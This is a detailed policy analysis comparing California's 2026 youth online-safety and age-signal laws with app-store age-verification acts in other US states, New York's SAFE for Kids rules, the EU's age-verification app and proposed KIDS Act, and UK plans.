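In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" SB 1119, including its requirements to determine users' ages, assess risks, undergo audits and connect young people with crisis support. It also argued that AI is not social media, and said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity in a given week. Those teenagers may also use it for companionship.

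Three days later, OpenAI's head of global policy made the same case publicly in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). Neither document mentions the device signal or the two-hour limit. Both defend memory, which OpenAI says helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. The letter credits lawmakers with preserving responsible uses of memory for users aged 13 to 17. This is only partly true for users under 16, because the law allows safety-related uses of memory at any age but lets operators turn memory on by default only for users aged 16 or 17.

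OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly in contact with Newsom before the vote. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI would not comment on the record about the contact, and that it was unclear whether Altman had influenced any changes to the bill.

### A chatbot in a browser

Suppose a 14-year-old girl uses a companion chatbot on the website of a company that has no app in a covered store. The company is not a developer under the DAAA, so no operating system provider has to send it a signal. It must either meet the SB 976 standard or protect every user. Under the proposed SB 976 rules, a birthday she typed into the website would not be enough.

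The Assembly privacy committee wrote in its 1 July analysis of SB 1119 that AB 1856 would extend the DAAA to websites, but lawmakers removed that part of AB 1856 the same day.

A website can avoid the age check by giving every visitor the protections meant for children, but it then has to recognise returning visitors to enforce a limit of two hours a day. It could require accounts or track browsers, but both mean collecting more data about people it may not otherwise need to identify. A visitor without an account also can't have a linked parent, so the default settings stay as they are.

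### When a company's prediction contradicts the signal

Suppose the girl uses a chatbot app and her phone sends the signal "18 or over", but after months of conversations the company's software predicts that she is under 18. As with any other app, the company must go by the signal unless its prediction amounts to clear and convincing information. Even if it doesn't, the company can give her a safer chatbot and offer her a way to prove that she is an adult, much as OpenAI does when its estimate changes.

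The risk in this approach falls mainly on adults. A 25-year-old whose phone has sent the correct age bracket may still have to show a document or take a selfie to get the adult version back. The DAAA's fines apply per affected child, so the company risks little by mistakenly treating an adult as a child.

When the signal indicates a younger user than the software predicts, the signal should usually prevail. If a phone sends "13 to 15" and the software predicts an adult, the company would take a considerable risk by relying on the prediction. A successful identity check would be much better evidence that the user is an adult.

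### The new design code

AB 2246 covers a much wider range of services than SB 1119. It applies to businesses, as the California Consumer Privacy Act defines them, whose online services children are likely to use. Signs of this include cartoons or games that appeal to children, advertising aimed at them, and research showing that they make up a significant part of the audience (CalMatters, 2026). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), the bill replicates parts of the 2022 code and leaves out provisions that federal courts found unconstitutional.

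A business must either estimate which users are children, with a level of certainty appropriate to the risks of its data practices, or give all users the privacy and data protections meant for children. For children, the business must:

- set privacy settings to a high level by default
- explain its terms in language suited to their age
- collect and keep only the personal information the service needs, with limited exceptions
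- avoid profiling them by default, unless it has safeguards and the profiling is necessary for the service or benefits the child
- collect their precise location by default only when strictly necessary, and show them when it does
- show them when a parent or anyone else is monitoring them

The maker of a simple drawing app could give everyone children's settings and lose very little. A music service that recommends songs based on each person's listening history has more reason to learn its users' ages, because treating everyone as a child would restrict how it profiles adults.

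AB 2246 doesn't include the SB 976 fallback. A regulator could also decide that an unverified age from a phone is too uncertain for a service with risky data practices, even though the DAAA treats that age as actual knowledge.

Other duties apply whichever option a business chooses. It must take reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm to children:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological harm
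- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

SB 1119 uses almost the same list, so an operator's chatbot risk assessment should also help it comply with AB 2246. But AB 2246 doesn't require a business to monitor or remove other people's content, or to keep children from seeing any particular media.

The law also lets a child cancel a contract provision if the child or a parent entered into the contract because of a design feature of the service. Such contracts could include terms of service, although courts will have to decide when a design feature caused someone to agree to them.

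### A citation to the wrong subdivision

The final text of AB 2246 requires businesses to estimate age "pursuant to subdivision (b) of Section 1798.501 of the Civil Code". Orrick's tracker confirms the citation. In the original DAAA, subdivision (b) contained the developer's duty to request the signal and the rule on actual knowledge. AB 1856, which Newsom signed the same day as AB 2246, moved those provisions to subdivision (d). Subdivision (b) now only bars operating system providers from sharing the signal for purposes the act doesn't require.

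Read literally, AB 2246 therefore requires a business to estimate ages under a provision that does not concern age estimation. A business could argue that the reference to that provision has no effect and that it may use any method with a reasonable level of certainty. A company accused of failing to estimate ages properly might even argue that the duty is too unclear to enforce.

A court would more likely treat the citation as a mistake. The citation appeared in earlier versions of AB 2246, when subdivision (b) still contained the developer's duties. The California Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the April version, explained that businesses would estimate age with the device-based system from AB 1043. SB 1119 avoids the problem by referring to the whole DAAA.

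The error should make little difference to a company with an app, which must request the signal under the DAAA anyway. It matters more to a website with no app. If the citation refers to the device signal, the website cannot obtain one and may have to give every user the child protections. If the citation has no effect, the website could choose its own way to estimate ages. The Attorney General can adopt regulations to clarify AB 2246, and the legislature could correct the citation by changing one letter.

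## App-store checks and platform checks in other US states

California accepts the age someone types into a phone and doesn't require a parent to approve each app. Utah, Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have passed stricter laws, called App Store Accountability Acts, which require app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. New York's law regulates social media platforms rather than phones or app stores, and requires each platform to determine whether a user is an adult before showing them an addictive feed.

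| State and who checks | Accepted evidence of age | Parent's role | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (operating system, under the DAAA) | A typed age or birth date | Enters a child's age at setup | Attorney General: up to $2,500 or $7,500 per child | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Texas (app store) | "Commercially reasonable" verification | Approves downloads and purchases | Attorney General | In force during an appeal |
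| Utah (app store) | Commercially available methods; for a minor, these must include a parent's statement | Approves downloads and purchases | Lawsuits by minors and parents: at least $1,000 per violation | Starts 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana (app store) | Commercially available methods; for a minor, a parent's statement can suffice with other account data | Approves downloads, purchases and use of preloaded apps | Attorney General: up to $10,000 per violation | Starts 1 July 2027 |
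| New York (social media platform) | Certified estimation, inference or verification | Can allow the feed and night-time notifications | Up to $5,000 per violation | Rules start 25 January 2027 |

Alabama's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows Louisiana's, but Alabama's Attorney General will write rules on how app stores check ages, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

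### A parent's consent for each app

Utah passed the first of these acts in March 2025 and revised it a year later. Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026), a store must verify the age category of anyone in Utah who opens an account. If the user is a minor, the store must link the account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads or buys an app or makes an in-app purchase.

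Before asking for consent, the store must tell the parent what personal data the app collects and shares, and how the developer protects it. If the developer later changes the kinds of data it collects, or adds advertisements to an app that had none, the store must ask the parent for consent again.

Under Utah's law, apps receive information much like what California's law provides. Utah uses the same four age brackets, and a developer must request the user's bracket and confirmation that a minor's parent has consented. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Utah First State to Amend its App Store Accountability Act* therefore classifies the DAAA as a modified form of these acts. That classification fits the data apps receive, but the DAAA doesn't require age verification or parental consent, the two parts of Utah's law that a family would notice most.

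Utah also lets developers tell an app store to stop minors from downloading their apps, and the store must comply. Film studios failed to get this option in California, where committee staff worried that such a rule would take the decision away from families. Utah's rule does so, because parents can't approve an app that its developer has blocked for minors.

In Texas, developers must also assign age ratings to their apps and to each in-app purchase, according to Wiley Rein. Under Utah's revised act, parents see a rating if one exists, but nobody is required to create one.

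States also differ on apps that a child might need in a crisis. Texas exempts certain emergency-service apps from parental consent, according to *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), an order from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas. Utah and Louisiana removed similar exemptions in 2026. *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, suggests that Louisiana's lawmakers may have feared that a court would treat an exemption for one type of app as a restriction based on content. Removing the exemption might make the law easier to defend, but a 15-year-old who wanted a crisis hotline's app because of trouble at home would need a parent's permission to download it.

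### How much verification the stores must do

Utah and Louisiana rely heavily on what a parent says to verify a child's age, so not every child will have to produce a document. In Utah, the check on a minor must include a parent's statement of the child's age, together with other age information from the account. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 977* (2026) allows a store to use a statement from someone it reasonably believes to be the parent, along with information the store collects in the ordinary course of business. When a parent sets up the child's account, this evidence is only a little stronger than the birth date a parent in California would type.

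The laws differ more in how they treat someone who claims to be an adult. A store in Utah or Louisiana must test that claim with methods "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", while a phone in California can accept it without checking. The stricter approach should catch more 15-year-olds who give a false birth date, but it also requires adults to go through a check before they can download a weather app.

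Neither state gives a full list of acceptable methods. Louisiana names one, a real-time system authorised by the commissioner of its Office of Motor Vehicles.

The store must also verify that the person consenting as the parent is an adult. Confirming that this adult is the child's parent is harder, and Utah requires only a reasonable belief. A child's 19-year-old brother might pass the check by claiming to be the child's guardian.

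Utah's act covers phones and tablets, while Louisiana's also covers computers, games consoles and virtual reality headsets. Both put the check in the app store, so a teenager can avoid it by opening the same service in a browser.

When a developer's own records disagree with the app store about a user's age, Utah requires the developer to use the lower age category when it first sets the user's safety features. If the store reports 16 or 17 and the developer's records indicate 12, the user gets the settings for a child under 13, although a parent may adjust them afterwards. This rule is simpler than California's test of "clear and convincing" information and more protective of children, but a developer's careless guess could put an older teenager on a young child's settings.

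In Louisiana, a developer may rely on the app store's age information unless it has actual knowledge that its own information is more accurate. In that case, it must use its own information or the lower of the two ages.

Louisiana also adopted a special rule for "family account applications", an idea that the legislator who wrote California's act rejected. These are mainly paid services with profiles for several people, where only adults can open an account and the developer verifies that the main account holder is an adult. The developer may apply that adult's age range to the app and let the account holder state the ages of the people using the other profiles. A streaming company would find this easier to follow than California's rule, but a free game with family profiles might not qualify.

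### Lawsuits, fines and postponed dates

Only the Texas act is in force so far. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it from 28 May 2026, and the Supreme Court left it enforceable in July, as Smalley reported in *Supreme Court allows Texas app law requiring age verification to take effect*.

Apple had prepared to send age categories to apps in Utah and Louisiana in mid-2026, when those states' laws were due to begin. Both legislatures then postponed their laws by a year. After May 2027, app stores in Utah will have another 12 months to check existing account holders. Apps already on a phone can generally stay there unless a parent withdraws consent or the app changes significantly. Louisiana's law requires a check only when someone creates an account, so a teenager who already has one may not be checked.

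Utah's amendments also ended enforcement by the state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, dropped its lawsuit on 21 April 2026, after Utah's Attorney General confirmed that no government body could enforce the act. According to Deseret News (2026), the remaining law lets parents sue companies that fail to get their consent to app downloads.

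The text is narrower than that. Families can sue a store only if it harms them by doing one of the following:

- enforcing a contract or terms of service against a minor without a parent's consent
- knowingly misrepresenting what it tells parents when it asks for consent
- sharing age data unlawfully

The provision creating the right to sue doesn't mention the subsection that requires age verification and consent before a download. A father whose daughter downloaded an app without his consent would therefore need to show something more, such as that the store had enforced its terms against her. If he won, he would receive the greater of his actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus his legal costs. Companies wanting to challenge the act in court may have to wait for such a case, according to McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*.

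Louisiana's Attorney General can seek larger sums, but must first give a company 45 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time and states in writing that it won't happen again, the Attorney General can't sue over it. A store could therefore ignore the law until it received a notice and still avoid a fine, at least the first time.

### New York's rules for platforms

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act dates from 2024, and the Attorney General released the final rules on 28 July 2026. They cover a platform if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time there on addictive feeds over any six-month period. For example, if users average an hour a day on an app and spend 15 minutes of that on its recommended feed, the feed takes up 25% of their time and the rules apply. California's AB 1709 covers any service where an addictive feature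 is "a significant part", but doesn't set a percentage.

Before it shows someone the feed, the platform must determine that she is an adult or get a parent's consent. It also needs a parent's consent to send a minor notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. If the parent refuses, the platform must still let the minor use the service without the feed, as ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains. AB 1709, by contrast, lets a platform delete the accounts of everyone under 16 instead of building a version without the feed.

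A platform can use age verification or age estimation. New York defines age estimation as analysing a physical or behavioural characteristic, such as a face or voice. Its rules have a separate category, "age inference", for conclusions drawn from other verified information, such as the history of an email address or activity on the platform.

A birth date typed into a phone doesn't seem to fit any of these categories, since an inference must rest on something other than a direct statement of age. A platform could therefore follow California's signal under AB 1709 and still need a separate check in New York, unless the user says they are a minor. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026) reported that platforms must verify users who claim to be over 17.

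### Limits on mistakes

New York's rules cap the rate at which an age-assurance method may mistake minors for adults, which California's proposed SB 976 rules do not. The percentages below come from Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*.

| Actual age | Highest permitted error rate | Errors per 10,000 minors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 100 |
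| 14 to 15 | 2% | 200 |
| 16 | 8% | 800 |
| 17 | 15% | 1,500 |

The limits are looser for older teenagers, who are harder to distinguish from adults. A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it, and an accredited outside body must test and certify it every year. Andy Lulham, an executive at the age-check company Verifymy, called the limits for 16- and 17-year-olds pragmatic. Verifymy sells checks based on email addresses, so it benefits from rules that allow them.

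New York's error rates don't include inconclusive results. If every method a platform offers is inconclusive, and the platform doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor, it may presume that she is an adult. California's proposed SB 976 rules would instead withhold the feed. New York's approach avoids restricting adults whom the software can't classify, but it could let in minors whom the error rates don't count. The annual tests do measure how often a method is inconclusive, which should at least make the problem visible.

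Testers must measure how often a method mistakes adults for minors, but certification sets no limit on these errors. Winecoff (2026), in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, argued that the lack of a limit encourages platforms to choose methods that wrongly shut adults out of the feed. For instance, a platform could meet the limits for teenagers by treating everyone who looks younger than 25 as a minor, and many 20-year-olds would then have to appeal.

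Winecoff also wanted more attention to how well a platform's whole system works. For example, a platform might let users try two methods and treat them as adults if they pass either one. If each method wrongly passed 2% of 15-year-olds, and the errors were unrelated, almost 4% would get through.

### Identification, deletion and records

According to Inside Privacy, a platform that accepts government identification must also offer a method that doesn't require it, and at least one way to appeal must work without it. But a platform doesn't generally have to offer more than one method. If its only method is a face scan, a user who dislikes face scans may have no alternative until she appeals. Winecoff thought a choice of methods should be a basic requirement.

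Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act* reports that platforms may collect only the minimum data they need for a check, and must delete it or remove identifying details immediately afterwards. However, they must keep a record of the attempted check, when they made the determination, which method succeeded and whether the user was an adult for at least five years. They must keep test results and certifications for ten years.

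A platform would delete a user's selfie but keep a note that a face estimate had classified the user as an adult, and when. The list of records kept for five years also includes "information collected for compliance". That phrase presumably refers to less sensitive information, since keeping selfies would contradict the deletion rule.

Parents must also go through a check. Before contacting a parent, the platform must tell the minor that the law requires parental consent and ask whether to proceed. It must then tell the parent that the child can use the service without the feed, so that the parent doesn't feel obliged to agree.

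New York's rules were still due to start in January when Alajaji (2026) wrote about them on 24 November in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*.

### Meta's settlement

In a settlement reached in August 2026, Meta also agreed to check ages in states that have none of these laws. The settlement resolves claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). It still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

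The consent judgment, the court order that puts the agreement into effect, contains detailed requirements for an age assurance framework. Winecoff wrote that Meta must use this framework to decide which users receive the judgment's protections.

The agreement binds only Meta, so it gives TikTok and YouTube no new duties. It also doesn't depend on the state laws, so if a court struck down AB 1709, which Meta has challenged, Meta would presumably still have to carry out the checks it had agreed to.

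In California, Meta will have to use the framework alongside the device signal. If Meta's own system suggests that a user is 14 but the signal from her phone identifies her as an adult, the settlement might require Meta to give her a teenager's protections, even if its evidence is too weak to override the signal under the DAAA. The DAAA seems to allow this.

### A 15-year-old in Los Angeles, Salt Lake City and New York

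In June 2027 a 15-year-old girl gets a new phone, creates an app store account with her mother's help, and downloads a video app. People spend most of their time on the app in its recommended feed. The table covers only the laws described here, assuming they start on schedule.

| | Los Angeles | Salt Lake City | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the phone and account | Her mother enters her age | The store checks her age, partly from her mother's statement, and links their accounts | No check under the SAFE for Kids Act |
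| Downloading the app | No consent needed | Her mother must consent | No consent needed |
| How the app learns her age | The signal "13 to 15" | The same bracket from the store, with proof of consent | She says she is a minor, or the platform checks |
| Recommended feed | Not allowed, even if her mother agrees | The app store act doesn't restrict it | Allowed only if her mother agrees |
| Using the app without the feed | The platform can offer this or delete her account | Not covered by the act | The platform must offer this |

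In Salt Lake City, her mother can keep the app off the phone, but once she approves it, Utah's act gives her no control over the feed. In New York, she can't use the SAFE for Kids Act to block the app, but she can refuse the feed. In Los Angeles, the DAAA doesn't require her consent to the download, and AB 1709 bans the feed even if she would allow it.

Suppose the girl sets up the phone alone and claims to be 19. In Los Angeles, the app receives "18 or over" and will probably show her the feed. In Salt Lake City, the store has to check her claim, and if it finds that she is a minor, she can't download the app without a parent's consent. In New York, she can download the app, but the platform must check her age before showing her the feed. In testing, its method must not mistake more than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds for adults, though it might be less accurate if the girl has her older sister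 do a face scan for her.

She could also watch in a browser instead of the app. In Salt Lake City, that avoids the store's check. In Los Angeles, the website may receive no signal, so the platform would have to rely on SB 976 instead. In New York, the platform has to make the same determination as in the app.

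## Europe's common age-check system

The European Union (EU) is building a system that lets people keep a proof of age on their phones and show it to services that ask for it. A passport, identity card, bank or other trusted source must first confirm the age. California's signal also comes from a phone, but it carries an age that an account holder typed in.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes the design as an open-source app that each country can adapt. It wants all 27 member states to offer a version by 31 December 2026. EU law doesn't yet require social media companies to use the app, but a regulation the Commission proposed in September 2026 would.

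### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 28, platforms that children can use must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give children a high level of privacy, safety and security. The article doesn't set a minimum age or specify how platforms should determine a user's age.

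In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on meeting this duty. They aren't binding, but they show companies what the Commission expects. According to the summary in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026), platforms should make children's accounts private by default, prevent unknown accounts from contacting children, and switch off features that contribute to excessive use. They should also put safeguards around any AI chatbots they include.

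The guidelines call for age verification on high-risk services, such as pornography or gambling sites, and on any platform offering something for which EU or national law sets a minimum age, which can include social media. The method should be accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory.

The Commission defines age verification more narrowly than California's lawmakers do, as the use of electronic identification to determine whether someone meets an age threshold. A birth date typed into a phone would count in Europe as age assurance, but not as verification. Better Internet for Kids, an EU website for families, calls typing a birth date "easy to cheat", but it is referring to a box on a website, which a child usually fills in alone, rather than a phone's setup screen.

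Article 28 prescribes no method for checking age, but the Commission can still act against a platform whose checks are weak. On 29 April 2026, it charged Facebook and Instagram with breaching the DSA by failing to keep out children under 13, according to The Star's *EU urges fast rollout of age-verification app to protect minors online* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, found it unclear whether the verification tools the Commission is promoting would be voluntary or mandatory.

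The DSA Observatory's *The Commission's approach to age assurance* (2025) argued that the guidelines overstate how proportionate age verification and estimation are, and neglect data protection. The objection matters legally because Article 28 requires only proportionate measures.

### From a national app to a digital wallet

The Commission's design, which it calls a blueprint, consists of technical specifications and a working app. A country can offer the age check as a separate app, as part of its European Digital Identity Wallet, or both. The wallet is a phone app that holds a person's official identity data and other credentials. EU law requires each country to provide at least one free wallet, but nobody has to use one.

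The separate app is partly a stopgap. Slides from a January event of Stiftung Datenschutz (2026), a German data protection foundation, describe it as a bridge until wallets are widely available, which was expected at the end of 2026. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Commission's September proposal would make wallets the long-term layer for verifying age.

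By law, countries must provide a wallet by the end of the year, but the Commission has only recommended that they provide an age check by then. It also asked each country for an implementation plan by 30 June.

The European Commission said in October 2025 that countries can change the app's branding and language but not its privacy features. *Showing your ID to get online might become a reality*, by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had found that many of the privacy protections in an early version of the specifications were optional. Both could be right, since a company that built its own app from the specifications might leave out an optional protection that the official app includes. How much freedom such a company has will depend on the EU Age Verification Scheme, the rulebook the Commission is preparing for approved apps and issuers.

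### How someone gets and uses a proof of age

Suppose a 20-year-old woman in Madrid wants to use a gambling site, and Spain offers a version of the app.

1. She installs the app and proves her age. In a demonstration that Biometric Update described in April 2026, the user scans a passport and takes a video selfie, and the app compares them on the phone without sending data to an outside server. She could instead use an EU identity card, a banking app that has her birth date, or a service counter.
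2. An approved issuer, which may be a public body or a private company, provides a digitally signed proof that she is over 18. Her phone stores the proof, which doesn't contain her name or birth date.
3. The gambling site asks whether she is over 18, and she uses the app to answer.
4. The site checks that the proof comes from an issuer on the Commission's list. It receives the answer "true" and lets her in.

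The Commission also plans a list of trusted apps. Without one, someone could write an app that misused a genuine proof, and the site could not easily detect it.

The proof gives the site only one fact about her, but the site may have much more information from other sources. If she opens a betting account, she will probably have to give her name and payment details anyway. The design is most useful on sites that otherwise wouldn't need to know who she is.

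The wrong person can also use a genuine proof. If her 16-year-old brother borrows her unlocked phone, he might be able to use her proof, depending on whether the app asks for a PIN or fingerprint each time. California's signal has the same weakness on a shared device.

### How the design tries to prevent tracking

A signed proof can work like a serial number. If the woman's phone showed the same proof to a gambling site and a dating site, the two companies could compare copies and see that they had the same visitor. If the issuer had also kept a copy, either site could help the issuer identify her.

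Because the list of issuers is published, a site can check the signature without asking the issuer about the woman, so the issuer doesn't learn from the check that she is gambling. The app can also give each site a different file to stop sites from comparing them. The design's strongest protection is a zero-knowledge proof.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The woman's phone can use one to show the site that it holds a valid signed proof of age without sharing the signed file itself.

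The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, a technical portal, describes zero-knowledge proofs as the basis of the system's privacy guarantees and says that nobody can use the system to link visits to different services. In October 2025 the Commission expected to add the proofs by the end of the year, but in the January slides the date was the first quarter of 2026. When the Commission declared the app ready in April, the proofs were ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones, Biometric Update reported, so they weren't yet in general use.

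Until the iPhone version was finished, iPhone users were to receive a batch of proofs, apparently for one use each. Using each proof only once should stop two websites from recognising the same visitor. It gives less protection against an issuer that keeps copies and cooperates with a website, because each proof could still be traced to the person who received it. Users' privacy would then depend on the issuer following the rules.

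### How the credential differs from California's signal

| | California's age signal | The EU credential |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the age | An account holder's entry | A passport, identity card, bank record or service counter |
| Who checks it | Nobody is required to | The app or issuer, before the proof reaches the phone |
| What the service receives | One of four age brackets | True or false for one age, such as 15 or 18 |
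| When it receives the answer | When a user downloads and launches an app | When a user presents the proof |
| Whose age it is | The device's primary user | The person who obtained the proof |
| Websites without an app | No signal | They can accept the proof |
| Who must use it | Operating systems, app stores and developers | No general duty yet |

The two systems also differ in whether a service can identify children. In California, an app can learn from the signal that a user is a child, even if the child would prefer to hide it. The European proof mainly shows that someone is old enough. A service that receives no proof can't tell whether its visitor is 12 or is a 50-year-old who never installed the age-check app, so a strict service has to turn both away. Adults therefore have to do much of the work, since they need to obtain a proof before they can use something that the law already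 lets them use.

California's system is easier for families because age is entered only once, at device setup, and adults don't need identity documents. The European check gives much stronger evidence of age. A 15-year-old in Los Angeles can claim to be 19 by typing a false birth date into a phone. In Madrid he would need someone else's phone or document, and the selfie check should catch many attempts to use a borrowed passport.

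The EU credential also reveals less than California's age signal. A "13 to 15" signal shows a weather app that its user is a young teenager, even if the app has no use for that information. The EU credential reveals only whether the user has reached the age that a service asks about. A service could still narrow the range by asking about several ages, for example by checking that a user is at least 15 but under 18.

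California's age signal is weaker evidence than the European credential, but its legal effect is clearer because it counts as actual knowledge of the user's age. The European recommendation has no equivalent rule, so a platform that accepts the credential must still show that its measures as a whole satisfy the DSA.

### One design, several age limits

McConvey (2026) reports in the Biometric Update article *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* that California's September laws aim to make device-based age checks the standard. Europe has a competing standard. It has one platform law and one technical design, while US states disagree about who should check ages. However, Europe's technology is more unified than its rules on who may use what.

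| Source | Age | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's expert panel | 13 for social media | Advice |
| France | 15 for social media | A court struck down the national ban |
| European Parliament | 16 for social media and AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent | A request to the Commission |
| The Commission's KIDS Act | 15 for a social media account of one's own | A proposal |
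| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 13 to 16, depending on the country, for consent to data processing | In force |

*The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both of the first two ages were still under consideration three days before the Commission published its proposal. The European Parliament states its position in *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, notes the variation in the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, in its comments on the DSA guidelines.

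In May, Cork Safety Alerts' *EC President Proposes EU-Wide Social Media Age Limit and Age Verification App* reported that Denmark and nine other member states were seeking to introduce their own minimum ages for social media. JURIST's *EU Commission announces age-based restrictions for minors across social media platforms* (2026) quoted Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, who opposed bans altogether. She said that children would quickly find ways around them and that responsibility belongs with governments and companies.

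France's Constitutional Council struck down a law barring children under 15 from social media, according to Inside Privacy. The council considered the ban a disproportionate limit on free expression and also found that the legislature had not provided the legal safeguards needed to protect privacy during age checks. A well-designed common app might help with the second problem, but the law would still have to contain the safeguards.

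In its recommendation, the Commission accepts that a country can set a minimum age for a service, but says that national law can't add duties for online platforms, including duties to verify age, because the DSA already covers them. A country must notify the Commission of a draft law on online services and then normally wait three months before adopting it. If it doesn't notify the Commission, its courts can't enforce the law against individuals.

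The same document encourages countries to "mandate the use of age verification methods" that follow the EU scheme, which seems to conflict with the ban on national verification duties. The Commission may mean that a country can specify the EU method where the DSA already calls for verification, or it may be referring to services other than online platforms. A government drafting a law would need the Commission to clarify this.

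### National apps in December 2026

The European Commission listed Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain as preparing customised national versions of the app. By April it counted seven "front-runner" countries, which were choosing between a separate app and a national wallet, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders unveil privacy-focused app to tackle age checks and online risks*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in May that Denmark's app was due by summer.

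In early December, the Commission's target date was still a few weeks away. Meeting it would give every country an age check, but people in Athens and Copenhagen might use different apps and issuers to prove their age. The common specifications should let a website accept proofs from both, though this depends as much on the shared lists of issuers and apps as on the apps themselves.

### The proposed KIDS Act

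The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, a week after Newsom signed California's laws. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents a single age as a way to replace diverging national rules. As an EU regulation, the act would apply directly in every EU country.

Children under 15 couldn't open their own accounts on social networks or video-sharing platforms. Parents could open restricted accounts for children aged 13 or 14, limited to one hour a day. A parent could shorten that hour but not extend it, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a legal analysis published by Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research. Children under 13 could use only suitable video services, through protected access on a parent's account.

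Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the act would require online services and app stores to deploy the EU app. Social media and video platforms would have to verify the age of anyone opening a new account. For existing accounts, they could infer age from evidence such as the account's creation date or a registered credit card.

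Platforms would have six months to determine which existing users were under 15, and would then have to deactivate any account whose owner's age they couldn't establish. This is harsher on adults than California's proposed SB 976 rules, under which an adult whose age is uncertain would lose her recommended feed but keep her account.

California is stricter in one respect, because AB 1709 bans recommended feeds for 15-year-olds, while Europe's proposed KIDS Act would let them open an account without a parent. The KIDS Act would still ban addictive features for everyone under 18, along with feeds that use profiling to draw minors towards harmful content.

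Dreyer notes that the age limit applies to accounts, so a child could still watch videos on a site that doesn't require one. The proposal doesn't cover messaging services, although strangers often contact children there. It also doesn't change the GDPR's consent ages, so a 15-year-old in Germany could lawfully open an account but would still need a parent to consent to the processing of her data.

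The proposal drew objections from industry and civil liberties groups. Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, told Smalley that the Commission had left the technical and security standards to later legislation. Simeon de Brouwer of EDRi pointed out that adults would need identity documents and a smartphone to prove their age, which would exclude some marginalised people.

Parliament and the member states must approve the act before it becomes law, and the Commission was still collecting comments in the autumn, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Parliament prefers an age limit of 16, so the limit could well change. National laws already in force continue to apply until the act becomes law, as The Next Web (2026) reported in May.

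### Britain's plan for controls on devices

The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, has its own system, in which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces age assurance under the Online Safety Act, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the UK government has also announced a social media ban for under-16s.

On 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed the California package, Biometric Update reported that Britain would legislate for child safety controls on devices after a deadline had expired. The politician Lisa Nandy said the move showed that the government was acting quickly (McConvey, 2026, *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires*).

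A safety control changes what a device does, for example by blocking an image or preventing someone from opening an app, whereas an age signal does not block anything by itself.

A control can therefore protect a child on a foreign website that ignores British law, while California's signal works only if the developer responds to it. But a control that operates only on the phone gives a social media company no information about a user's age, so the company would still need another way to enforce the under-16 ban.

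Controls that apply only to children also require a way to establish that the phone's user is a child. British lawmakers would have to decide whether a typed birth date is enough or whether adults must prove their age to switch the controls off.

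## Whether a declared age is accurate, private and asked of the right company

Europe's planned app starts from a passport or another trusted record, while California accepts whatever birth date someone types into a phone. Supporters of California's approach claim that parents will usually enter the true age and children won't easily get around it, that a typed age is more private than an identity check, and that the company that provides the operating system is the right one to ask. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Australia, which has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts since 10 December 2025.

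### Whether parents will enter the true age

As Biometric Update pointed out, the California act relies on parents to state their children's ages truthfully. This is more reasonable at setup than later. A father setting up a tablet for his ten-year-old has little reason to lie, because no app has blocked the child from anything yet.

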